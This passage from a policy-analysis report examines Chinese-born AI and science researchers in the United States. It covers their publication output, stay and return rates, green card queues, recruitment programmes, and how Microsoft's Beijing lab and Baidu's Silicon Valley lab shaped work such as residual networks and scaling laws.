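That number is small compared with the 59,000 Chinese students in mathematics and computer science, most of whom will never do research. It is small enough that a hundred people a year deciding differently would matter.

### What Chinese doctoral students contribute

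The most detailed evidence is about chemistry. Gaulé and Piacentini collected the names of 21,154 people who finished American doctorates in chemistry and chemical engineering between 1999 and 2008, and used surnames and first names to identify 2,220 of them as Chinese. When they checked this method against hundreds of CVs, 88% of the students it labelled Chinese had first degrees from China and another 5% had them from Taiwan. They then collected each student's papers with their adviser from the graduation year and the three years before it.

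The Chinese students averaged 1.16 first-author papers, against 0.93 for the other students. Their departments or advisers could explain some of that gap, so Gaulé and Piacentini also compared students who had the same adviser. The Chinese students still wrote about 26% more first-author papers. The gap in citations was larger than the gap in papers, which suggests that the Chinese students weren't simply publishing more minor work.

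They also compared Chinese students with holders of the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which goes to about two in every thousand American science and engineering graduates. The fellows published far more than Chinese students overall, but they were at better departments. Among students at the same university, the two groups performed about equally well.

In a second test, which measured professors' output, each additional Chinese student was associated with 0.9 more papers a year for the adviser, and each additional student of any other background with 0.63. Both figures may be too high, because professors with large grants can afford more students and would publish more anyway. This bias is less likely to explain the difference between the figures, but Gaulé and Piacentini trust the student comparison more.

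They attribute the students' lead to selection. American departments found Chinese applications hard to judge and in practice admitted people from a few elite universities. Tsinghua and Peking University took about 3,000 of the ten million people who sat China's university entrance exam each year. Two other explanations fit the data poorly. In a 2001 survey, more of the Chinese students were heading for industry (36% against 26%), which counts against the idea that they published more because they wanted academic careers. They also did not work much longer hours. A survey of postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after the doctorate, found 50.5 hours a week for the Chinese and 49.8 for Americans.

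The selection explanation seems right to me only in that it fits the rest of the data best. It implies that an American department gains this much only if it gets the strongest Chinese applicants.

In the years that Gaulé and Piacentini studied, those applicants had few good options at home. By 2022 China was awarding almost twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States, by the CEA's count, so more of the strongest students can now stay. The study also follows students only until graduation, so it doesn't show whether the lead lasted.

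There seems to be no equivalent study of computer science. A similar lead is plausible, because the work is organised in a similar way and Chinese applicants to computing programmes come through the same universities. Its size could be quite different, though, because computer science students publish at conferences and spend summers at companies.

### Whether they displace American students

Whether Chinese students displace American students depends largely on whether the number of places is fixed. A master's programme can add places when more fee-paying students apply. Undergraduate computing is less flexible, and the CEA notes that some universities limit places in AI-relevant degrees, but foreign students earn only about one in nine of those degrees. Doctoral places depend on grants and teaching budgets, so displacement is most likely at this level.

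Almost no Chinese students came to the United States before 1978, and then many arrived suddenly. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, used this change to measure the students' effect on mathematics professors. The new students tended to work with Chinese-American advisers, giving them a pool of talent that their colleagues largely lacked. Gaulé and Piacentini found the same matching in chemistry, where 29% of Chinese professors' students were Chinese, against 10.5% of all students. In mathematics, the Chinese-American advisers became more productive, while comparable advisers of other backgrounds took on fewer students and published less. The new students seem to have shifted places and output from one group of mathematics professors to another, with little gain overall.

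Mathematics is close to the worst case for displacement of domestic students, because its departments have little grant money to create places. Computing has grown much more. CSET found that the number of domestic graduate students in AI-related programmes had not risen since 1990, while foreign students came to make up two-thirds of the total. Foreign students therefore supplied the growth without reducing domestic numbers. But interest in computing grew enormously over those decades, and domestic numbers might have grown too if departments had recruited fewer people from abroad. Flat domestic enrolment does not show whether foreign students took places that domestic students would have filled.

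In 2025 computing departments reported 10,817 doctoral applications from domestic students and 1,710 offers to them, a rate of about 16%. For international students they reported 36,450 applications and 4,245 offers, or about 12%. Both rates are somewhat too high because more departments reported offers than applications, but domestic applicants had better odds. This makes it hard to argue that departments prefer foreign students, though it doesn't settle the matter, since domestic applicants may have been stronger on average. Departments also can't say that no Americans want the places, because most domestic applications did not lead to offers. The number of applicants is unclear, since one person may apply to ten departments.

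Foreign graduates could also displace Americans by pushing down scientists' salaries, so that fewer Americans find a doctorate worth the years it takes. Borjas has raised this possibility, and Gaulé and Piacentini accept it as a potential cost. It is a serious worry for fields with too many doctorates and too few jobs, but AI has had the opposite problem in recent years. The CEA found that job postings for AI software work grew by almost 32% a year between 2015 and 2022, while doctorates relevant to that work grew by 3% a year, and salaries were rising at 10% or more. Americans with a bachelor's degree in computing could earn high salaries without a doctorate, which probably explains their absence from doctoral programmes better than competition from abroad does.

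Simon goes further and writes that Chinese students "have not displaced US workers". The studies he cites near that claim cover patents, skilled-worker visas and company founders, not who gets a doctoral place.

Competition for places may be increasing. Among departments that report every year, domestic doctoral applications rose 44% between 2022 and 2025 and international ones 88%, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell in 2025. Since applicants were plentiful, the fall was probably due to a shortage of money for students. With fewer places, an offer to one applicant is more likely to mean that another doesn't get one.

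## Who stays in the United States after graduate school, and who leaves

A doctoral student does about six years of research at an American university, but where the graduate works afterward matters more to both countries. Most Chinese science graduates have so far stayed in the United States. More than nine in ten of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The share fell to 83% for those who graduated between 2017 and 2019.

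The great majority still stay, but the proportion who leave has risen from less than a tenth to a sixth. People can cite these figures both to support and to dispute claims of an exodus.

### Three ways to measure staying

The quickest way to measure who stays is to ask graduates what they intend to do. Nearly all new doctoral graduates of American universities fill in a government questionnaire that asks where they plan to live. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020) found that in most scientific fields, 85% to 90% of Chinese graduates intended to stay in 2017. Intentions correlate strongly with what people later do, but graduates answer before they know whether the job or the visa will work out, and they can't foresee whether they will leave years later. Among graduates of all nationalities on temporary visas, the share planning to stay rose from 72.0% in 2018 to 75.8% in 2024, according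 to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. The 2024 class answered before Donald Trump returned to office.

An observed stay rate is the percentage of a graduating group who live in the United States on a particular date. NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science, estimates it from a survey sent to about a tenth of past graduates every two years. People who have moved abroad are less likely to reply. Suppose 80 of 100 graduates stay and 20 leave. If 70% of the stayers reply but only 40% of the leavers do, the survey gets 56 replies from inside the country and 8 from abroad, and the stay rate looks like 88% instead of 80%. Statisticians can give the replies from abroad more weight, but to choose the right weight they need to know how many graduates are abroad, which is what they are trying to find out. The problem was serious enough in the 2019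 survey that the National Science Foundation warned researchers about using it for single countries.

For the third measure, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, inferred where scientists lived from the institutions listed on their papers. This method includes people who ignore surveys but misses those who stop publishing. Its leave rate also counts Americans who take jobs abroad, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the stay rate for foreigners.

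### Chinese graduates in the official surveys

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) uses the 2017 survey to avoid the problems with the 2019 survey. Of the about 178,000 foreign students who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2000 and 2015, 77% were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90% for the 55,000 Chinese citizens in the group, 87% for Indians and 66% for everyone else.

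The 90% stay rate covers people who had held their degrees for anywhere from less than two years to sixteen years. Recent graduates can inflate a stay rate because they may still be on Optional Practical Training. Of the Chinese who graduated in 2014 and 2015, 94% were still in the United States, but 72% had only temporary status. The older classes are better evidence of settlement, and their stay rates were just as high. Of the Chinese who graduated in 2000 and 2001, 96% were still there. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the Chinese graduates who leave mostly do so right after graduating, while graduates from other countries, except India, leave gradually over many years.

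The newest official figures, in NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), show where people lived in February 2023. The table compares them with the rates from the previous edition.

| Chinese citizens who graduated in | Years since graduating | Still in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–12 (previous edition) | about 10 | 81% |
| 2012–14 (2026 edition) | about 10 | 85% |
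| 2015–17 (previous edition) | about 5 | 88% |
| 2017–19 (2026 edition) | about 5 | 83% |

The five-year stay rate fell by five points. Because the later group was also larger, the number of leavers rose from about 1,700 to about 2,700. People ten years out of graduate school became, if anything, more likely to be in the United States. If established Chinese scientists had been leaving in large numbers, the ten-year rate should have dropped too.

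These surveys are too noisy for small changes to mean much. The ten-year stay rate for computer scientists and mathematicians of all nationalities rose from 63% in the previous edition to 76% in the new one, and it is hard to think of a real-world cause for a jump that large. Part of it may come from a change in how NCSES classifies fields. The fall in the Chinese five-year rate is more believable because it continues a decline from the early 2000s.

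NCSES doesn't publish a stay rate for Chinese citizens with doctorates in AI. CSET estimates that more than 80% of people with American doctorates in AI, from all countries, stay for at least five years, which is close to the rate for Chinese citizens in all of science. If about 300 Chinese citizens a year earn American doctorates in AI, a fall in their stay rate from 88% to 83% would mean that about 15 more people leave from each year's class.

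Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, finds that about three-quarters of foreign doctoral graduates stay in the United States long term, compared with half of those with master's degrees and fewer than one in five of those with bachelor's degrees. Many engineers at AI companies have a master's degree but no doctorate, so the high stay rate for doctoral graduates is a poor guide to how many of these engineers stay.

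### Scientists who publish from abroad

Shvadron and colleagues used a database of dissertations that covers nearly all American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019. They used a language model to sort the dissertations into 18 technologies that the White House treats as security priorities, including AI. Matching graduates to their later papers is difficult because so many scientists share a name, so they trained a second model to do it, using careers that scientists had themselves entered in ORCID, a public registry of researchers. They kept only graduates with at least five matched papers.

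About 10% of these scientists were publishing from another country five years after graduating, 20% after ten years and 25% after fifteen. (A caption in the paper gives 12% at five years.) The leave rate rises and falls with the foreign share of graduates, which suggests most leavers are foreign. Foreign nationals make up 40% to 45% of the total. If every leaver were foreign, about half of the foreign scientists who kept publishing would have left within fifteen years.

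That upper limit is much higher than the surveys imply. In the 2026 table, 32% of graduates on temporary visas had left after about ten years. This group is roughly two-fifths of all graduates, so its departures come to about 13% of the total, compared with the 20% that Shvadron and colleagues found. Americans who move abroad account for some of the gap, and the surveys may have missed some people who left. The rest probably comes from counting only scientists who publish. A graduate who joins a secretive American AI company may never publish five papers and so be left out of the sample, while a classmate who becomes a professor in Shanghai is counted.

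Between 20% and 30% of AI graduates had left the United States fifteen years after graduating, a share the paper describes as above average. The share was nearly a third in quantum technology and less than a fifth in biotechnology. The AI figure covers only people who graduated by 2009, since later graduates have not been out for fifteen years. Most of them chose where to live when China had few places to do leading AI research.

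Since the mid-2000s, China has been the most common destination for graduates who leave the United States. Among leavers who graduated between 2015 and 2019, about half went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China. By these figures, roughly a fifth of the leavers, or about 2% of all active graduates, went to China within five years.

Shvadron and colleagues also asked which countries use a scientist's work. Patent applications cite earlier papers relevant to the invention, so the researchers counted the patents that cited each scientist's papers and grouped them by the owner's country. The last row of the table is what remains after the other two rows.

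| Owners of the citing patents | Papers from before the move | Papers from after the move |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 70% | 50% |
| In the destination country | 2% | 10% |
| In other countries | 28% | 40% |

They treat the 20-point fall as a rough estimate of what American companies lose when the scientist is no longer nearby. They also stress that the American share after the move is still five times the destination's, and conclude that the United States gains from training foreign scientists even when those scientists leave.

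American owners also account for about 50% of patent citations to foreign science in general. Once scientists leave, American companies use their work about as much as they use the work of foreigners who never studied in the United States. The American lead reflects how much American companies patent, and the figures don't show a lasting tie to former students. Training still helps the United States if it improves the scientists' later work, but the comparison doesn't measure that.

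The 10% for destination countries is an average across countries of very different sizes. China's technology industry is much larger than most, so its companies may pick up considerably more than 10%. Patents are also a poor guide to AI in particular, because they would rarely cover the practical experience a returning researcher brings, such as knowing which loss spikes to ignore in a training run.

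In their first five years, scientists who stayed published 2.5% more papers than those who left, and each paper drew 10.4% more citations from patents. This may be because stronger graduates get the American job offers. Working in the United States may also improve people's output, which Shvadron and colleagues say they can't fully rule out.

### One hundred AI researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang ran the most direct test for AI. They took the 100 people in MacroPolo's NeurIPS 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and a post at an American institution, and in 2025 they looked up where each one worked. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

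If these 100 people are a random draw from all Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in America, the 95% range is about 79% to 92% for the true stay rate and about 6% to 17% for moves to China. Both ranges should be slightly wider, because some of the 100 may have written papers together.

Keeping 87% over six years means losing an average of about 2.3% of the remaining group each year. The ends of the range correspond to yearly losses of 3.9% and 1.4%. The China Initiative, the pandemic and Proclamation 10043 made conditions unfavourable for staying during these years.

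The 100 were also more settled than a class of new graduates, because they did not include anyone who had gone home before 2019. Most Chinese graduates who leave do so straight after their doctorate. The 87 could also include someone who had moved to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

Forty-one of the 87 now work for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Forty are professors, and the other six are finishing doctorates or hold temporary research posts. The ten who went to China took unusually senior positions. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. Losing 10% of the people could therefore mean losing more than 10% of the ability, though ten careers are too few to estimate how much more.

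### Why China's share rose although most people stayed

The conference counts seem to contradict this. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, 37% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions in 2019, and 56% were at American ones. The Carnegie Endowment put the share working in China at 69% in 2025, and The Economist's analysis of the same conference put it at nearly 70%, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

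Departures from the United States can explain only a small part of the rise. Of every 100 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in 2019, 56 were in the United States, 37 in China and 7 elsewhere. If a tenth of those in the United States had moved to China, as Sheehan and Zhuang found, China's number would have risen to about 43. The other 26 points must come mainly from people who were not NeurIPS authors in 2019, many of them students who never left China. City AM reports that about three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors in 2025 had continued their studies at home, and that nearly half of the researchers in China were still in education, compared with about 30% in the West.

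These figures also imply a rough return rate for people who went abroad. Of every 100 Chinese-origin authors in 2025, about 60 studied in China after their first degree, about 40 went abroad, and about 69 work in China. Even if all 60 who studied in China also work there, 9 of the 40 who went abroad must have returned, a little under a quarter. This rate is sensitive to rounding, and it is a minimum because some people who took doctorates in China now work elsewhere.

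A return rate of about a quarter is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's one in ten. Many returnees went home as soon as they had their degrees, while Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers were already working or studying in America in 2019. Other returnees studied in Britain or Singapore and never lived in the United States. A Chinese-origin researcher who joins an American company and stops submitting papers also counts as a stayer in a study that looks up people's jobs, but drops out of the next conference count. If 20 of the 41 company researchers stopped publishing, only 80 of the 100 would still be counted, and the ten in China would make up 13% of them instead of 10%.

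Results can differ even more depending on which group of people a study starts with. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, examined the careers of contributors to papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of these also returned to China. A sample drawn from DeepSeek papers can't measure how often people leave the United States, because someone who stayed at Google would rarely appear on one.

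A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that 70% of the AI researchers in their circle seemed to stay in the United States and 30% to go home. This is one person's guess, but it would fit the other evidence if new graduates leave more often than people with established careers.

### Pay, rank and the work on offer

Pay mostly favors staying in the United States. Pay packages in Silicon Valley are frequently two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that Chinese companies are closing the gap.

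Rank may matter more than pay to those who leave. Lee points to the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers that keep many Asian employees out of senior jobs in the United States. At least nine of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten leavers became founders, executives or professors in China. They might have reached similar positions in the United States, where three of the 87 stayers founded companies and forty are professors. But a researcher who is one of several hundred at Google can become the head of a laboratory by moving to Beijing, and the higher rank could outweigh a lower salary.

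Sheehan and Zhuang write that opportunities to do leading AI research in China were quite limited five or ten years ago, whereas Chinese companies now train frontier models. A Chinese graduate no longer has to work in a second language to do such research. The chance to do it in China is probably the attraction that has grown most, and it also helps explain why more students never go abroad. The Carnegie Endowment attributes China's improved retention to jobs becoming easier to find there and American visas becoming harder to get.

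Some of the pressure to leave comes from the American side. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the American government had racially profiled them. Flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025, which makes it harder to live far from ageing parents.

American science also looks less secure as a career than it did. In March 2025, about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States told the journal Nature that they were considering leaving, according to *China in Transition*, published by RIETI, a Japanese government research institute. Considering a move is a much weaker commitment than the plans new doctorates report. No stay rate yet covers the period since the poll, and the 2026 edition of the official statistics ends in February 2023.

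Going back has costs too. Lee mentions bureaucratic and political constraints on Chinese universities, and says that some returnees lose their international collaborators.

### Waiting for permanent residence

People born in any one country can receive at most 7% of green cards each year. Corrigan and colleagues cite a projection that a Chinese citizen who applied in the two main employment categories in 2020 would wait more than ten years, and an Indian citizen more than eighty. Until the card arrives, a new employer normally has to file its own petition, which makes it harder to change jobs and even harder to start a company.

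Kahn and MacGarvie (2020) studied how such delays affect people with scientific doctorates, and Shvadron and colleagues cite their work as evidence that immigration policy has a large effect on stay rates. The gap between the Indian and Chinese queues is another way to study the question. If long waits push people out, Indians should leave in greater numbers as the years pass. The table follows roughly the same graduates from the 2017 survey used by Corrigan and colleagues to the later NCSES estimates.

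| Graduates | In the US in February 2017 | In the US about ten years after graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Indian, 2010–11 (later figure: 2010–12) | 86% | 77% |
| Indian, 2012–13 (later figure: 2012–14) | 86% | 75% |
| Chinese, 2010–11 (later figure: 2010–12) | 85% | 81% |
| Chinese, 2012–13 (later figure: 2012–14) | 86% | 85% |

The Indian groups lost about ten points and the Chinese groups between one and four. The comparison is rough, because the graduating years and fields don't match exactly and the survey has the weaknesses described above. Opportunities in India may also have improved. Still, one would expect this pattern if very long queues drive people away.

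Green card delays seem to have had only a small effect on Chinese scientists so far. Most of those in the 2017 survey had green cards within about six years of graduating. People who joined the longer queue in 2020 have not waited long enough for the ten-year figures to show whether they give up.

### Recruitment schemes and the scientists who returned

Beijing has run recruitment programmes since 2006 to bring scientists home. The best known is the Thousand Talents Program of 2008. A version for younger scientists, the Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2011.

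Judging by stay rates, China's talent recruitment schemes attracted few established scientists. Nine years after Thousand Talents began, 96% of the Chinese who had earned American doctorates in 2000 and 2001 still lived in the United States. But a scheme could succeed without changing that figure much if the few people it brought back were exceptional.

The Stanford brief cites a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who collected more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They used names to identify ethnically Chinese scientists, and counted a scientist as a returnee when the person's affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. They found 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. In total they found nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States.

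A 45-fold increase exaggerates the change. The data start in 2003, so someone could count as a 2004 returnee only by publishing in one of these journals abroad in 2003 and then from China a year later, whereas a 2022 returnee could have published abroad at any time in the previous nineteen years. The number of Chinese scientists abroad and the number of papers from China also grew, which raised the count further. The increase is surely real, but the first few years are a poor baseline. The count also leaves out AI conferences, so it doesn't measure how many AI researchers returned.

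From 2003 to 2022, the more-cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became somewhat more likely to return to China relative to the less-cited half. The gap between their chances of returning grew by 3 percentage points, almost entirely because of chemistry. Returning chemists later outperformed similar scientists who stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists fell behind. These differences between fields are a reason not to apply the findings to AI without evidence from AI.

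Ru and colleagues also find gains for scientists in China who work with returnees. The citation-based quality of their research rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and was about 15% higher three years later. These scientists already had co-authors abroad, so the gain does not come just from having a foreign contact. One additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author, but a single hire is unlikely to help people they don't work with that much. Institutions that were improving for other reasons, such as new money, probably hired more returnees, and adjusting for how strong each institution already was would not remove this problem.

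### Foreign researchers in China

The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 count includes about 4,170 NeurIPS authors who worked in China. Only about a hundred of them earned their first degree in another country. The 30-to-one ratio in the same count implies that perhaps fifty of those earned it in the United States, and some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad for college.

To recruit researchers from abroad, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to foreigners over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Few AI researchers have responded so far. China still depends on keeping its own graduates and persuading some of those who left to return, while the United States draws on graduates from around the world.

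## Corporate research laboratories in the other country

Few foreign researchers move to China, but an American company can open a laboratory there and hire Chinese researchers who have never lived abroad. They learn the parent company's methods on the job, and the parent gets their results. When they leave, often for a company or university nearby, they take what they learned with them. The laboratory also publishes papers that anyone can read, including the parent's competitors.

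Chinese companies have done the same in the United States. The two best-documented cases are Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and Baidu's in Silicon Valley.

### Microsoft in Beijing

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998 and renamed it Microsoft Research Asia in 2001. Rick Rashid, who ran the company's research division, said in Microsoft's *Meeting of the Minds* (2002) that it opened the laboratory to hire talented Chinese researchers and to understand users in the world's fastest-growing technology market. The founding director, Kai-Fu Lee, planned to draw on Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which Microsoft said had more than 3,500 leading computer scientists and doctoral students between them.

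According to Microsoft, Microsoft Research Asia grew from a dozen employees to 350 in its first ten years, when it also had about as many interns. Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10* reported that the laboratory had taken on 2,500 student interns in all by 2008, about seven for every employee it had that year. Interns normally return to university and may later work for anyone, so they probably spread the laboratory's methods more widely than departing staff did.

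Some students stayed for years through a joint doctoral programme, in which they enrolled at a Chinese university but did their research at Microsoft under one of its scientists. Shuo Ren earned a doctorate in machine translation this way at Beihang University in Beijing, and now works on large-model training at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Microsoft also gave money to the universities. In June 2002, under what it called the Great Wall Plan, it promised China's education ministry 200 million yuan (about $24 million at the time) over three years for computer science teaching and research.

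Eric Chang, a senior director at the laboratory, argued in a Microsoft anniversary article that the laboratory's main advantage was that headquarters paid for everything, without conditions. He said researchers at other companies spend 30% to 80% of their time seeking outside grants or product budgets, and many professors spend half of theirs writing proposals. Chang has a degree from MIT, and Baining Guo, who joined in the same year, has a doctorate from Cornell. Students who had never left China could therefore work with people trained at American universities.

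A 2019 profile on Xi'an Jiaotong University's alumni site describes how this worked for one student, Xiangyu Zhang. He won an internship after doing well in an American mathematical modelling contest. Three interns started, but only one could stay. Jian Sun, a principal researcher, gave them a month to make a face-detection program run ten times faster, and Zhang did it in about three days. Sun became his doctoral supervisor and in 2013 steered him from face recognition to deep learning.

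Zhang began by reproducing AlexNet, the 2012 University of Toronto network that had revived interest in the field. It took him two months, and he wrote all the underlying code himself. His software could later spread one training job over several graphics processors, which his next project needed. A gifted student could rebuild the network from the published paper, but only with time, hardware and a supervisor who thought it worth doing.

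### Residual networks

Zhang and Sun's next project, with Kaiming He and Shaoqing Ren, became *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and more layers should let it recognise more complicated patterns. Beyond a certain depth, though, adding layers made networks worse. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, a plain 18-layer network got 27.94% of the images wrong and a plain 34-layer network got 28.54% wrong. The deeper network also made more mistakes on its training examples, so the cause could not be overfitting, in which a network memorises those examples.

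This was odd, because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying it and letting the extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Training evidently didn't reach that solution. The team added a shortcut that carries a block's input, x, around the block and adds it to the block's output, F(x), so that the result is F(x) + x. To pass the input along unchanged, the block now only has to push F(x) to zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x through several layers. The layers learn a correction to their input, called the residual.

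With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The team then trained a 152-layer network, and a combination of its networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The basic shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation, so others could adopt it easily. Kaiming He writes in *Kaiming He 何恺明* that virtually all generative AI models now use residual connections, including those behind ChatGPT.

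The idea built on American work. Zhang had studied the network with which Google won the 2014 contest and guessed that it trained well because it contained a short, direct route from input to output. He designed a complicated branching network around that guess. Kaiming He said the design was too complicated and suggested reducing it to its simplest form, in which the shortest route had no layers at all.

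None of the four authors had an American degree. Sun and Zhang both studied at Xi'an Jiaotong University from first degree to doctorate. Ren did his doctorate jointly with the laboratory, according to the University of Science and Technology of China's *Shaoqing Ren*. All four left Microsoft within about two years of the paper. Sun became chief scientist at Megvii, according to Xu (2022) in *Chief Scientist at Chinese AI Unicorn Megvii Dies of Sudden Illness*.

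| Author | At the laboratory | Next employer | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming He | Researcher, 2011–2016 | Facebook AI Research, 2016–2024 | Professor at MIT, part-time at Google DeepMind |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Joint doctoral student | Megvii, a computer-vision company in Beijing | Leading a Megvii team of more than 30 in 2019 |
| Shaoqing Ren | Joint doctoral student, 2011–2016 | Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company he co-founded, 2016–2020 | Vice president of the carmaker NIO since 2020, and professor at his old university since 2025 |
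| Jian Sun | Principal researcher | Chief scientist at Megvii from July 2016 | Died in June 2022 |

Three of the four went to Chinese companies. At Megvii, Zhang helped design ShuffleNet, a network light enough to run on a phone, which Android manufacturers used for face unlock. Part of the inspiration came from a paper Zhang had refereed by François Chollet, the creator of a popular deep-learning library. Zhang had reproduced one foreign network, simplified an idea from a second and adapted a third, all while living in China.

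It is harder to establish how much of this was due to Microsoft. Sun's test picked out a student who would probably have done well anywhere, and nobody seems to have compared the interns who stayed with equally strong students who narrowly missed a place. The best argument for a large effect is that China still offered few chances to do leading AI research in 2011, so an ambitious student would otherwise most likely have gone abroad. In that case the laboratory's main contribution may have been to keep people in China until Chinese companies could hire them.

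Alumni include senior leaders at DeepSeek and at SenseTime, a large Chinese computer-vision company, according to *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard. Chang called the alumni network one of Microsoft's greatest contributions to Chinese research and development. Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI, said the Chinese team had contributed to nearly every Microsoft product. Both men were speaking for the company, and neither gave figures.

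### Baidu in Silicon Valley

Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its Silicon Valley AI Lab in 2014 under Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. Like Microsoft's lab in China, it was meant to employ good researchers who did not intend to move to the parent company's country.

The laboratory's best-known early work is Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues' *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper by 34 authors on a speech-recognition system. Older systems chained together many hand-designed components, which differed for each language. Deep Speech 2 replaced the chain with neural networks that learned directly from recordings and transcripts, so the same method worked for English and Mandarin. The team also made training seven times faster than in its previous system, cutting a three-week experiment to three days. Baidu paid for this work in California, and the benefit to the company is clear because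 most of its customers speak Mandarin.

Two of those authors, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, also worked on *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The byline gives only "Baidu Research", so the paper does not show which office did the work. The researchers studied how much a model improves with more training data. They took subsets of a dataset, starting with about 0.1% and doubling each time. For each subset they searched for the best-performing model size, then plotted error against the amount of data. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

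In all four areas the error followed a power law,

error = α × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, α depends on the task and the model, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. The measured values were between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation β was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. At −0.5, four times as much would have been enough.

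Improvement was therefore expensive but predictable. A better model design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. A company could train a few small models, extend the curve from their results, and estimate the cost of a given accuracy before paying for it.

### Baidu's influence on the scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which became the standard reference for the claim that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. The last of its ten authors was Dario Amodei, the first-named author of *Deep Speech 2*. He had left Baidu for Google and then OpenAI, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Among other Baidu researchers, Bryan Catanzaro went to Nvidia, Narang to Google, and Heewoo Jun, a co-author of the 2017 study, to OpenAI, where he worked on a second scaling-law paper in 2020.

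The first OpenAI paper cites Baidu's 2017 study and calls it perhaps the closest earlier work. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cite both papers. When Baidu's team trained translation models of a fixed size, the error followed a power law in the amount of training data, plus a constant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a formula of the same shape, taken from OpenAI's second 2020 paper, with computing power in place of data. OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

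Despite these links, OpenAI may not have needed Baidu's study. Amodei has said in interviews that he noticed the pattern himself at Baidu, when his speech models kept improving as he gave them more layers and more data. *Deep Speech 2* contains such a test, and Hestness and colleagues, who published after Amodei had left Baidu, cite it as an earlier sign of a power law. The idea is also older than Baidu's laboratory, since Banko and Brill found a similar curve for a language task in 2001. The two teams also disagreed on an important practical point. Baidu's team found that the best model size grows more slowly than the data, whereas OpenAI's found in its first paper that it grows faster.

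The most defensible claim is that Baidu paid for some of the first systematic evidence on scaling, and that several people who worked on it or beside it took the experience to American companies. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have found its later scaling laws without them. Baidu gained little lasting advantage in language models from publishing first. It released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, months after ChatGPT.

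In both Beijing and California, most of the people whose later careers are known went to employers in the country where the laboratory was. The company that had paid for the work kept mainly the results.

### Other laboratories, and why companies open them

Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, and Tencent opened a laboratory in Bellevue, near Seattle, the same year under Dong Yu, a speech researcher it had hired from Microsoft. Both companies chose places where researchers already lived. American immigration law gives companies another motive, because a company that can't bring an engineer to the United States can employ the same person, or a similar one, abroad.

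The economist Britta Glennon studied how often this happens in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, which combines individual visa applications with data on American multinationals' foreign operations. The limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Employment at the foreign offices of companies that had relied heavily on the visa then rose 27% more than at those of companies that had not, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Restricting Immigration Leads US Employers to Move Jobs Elsewhere*.

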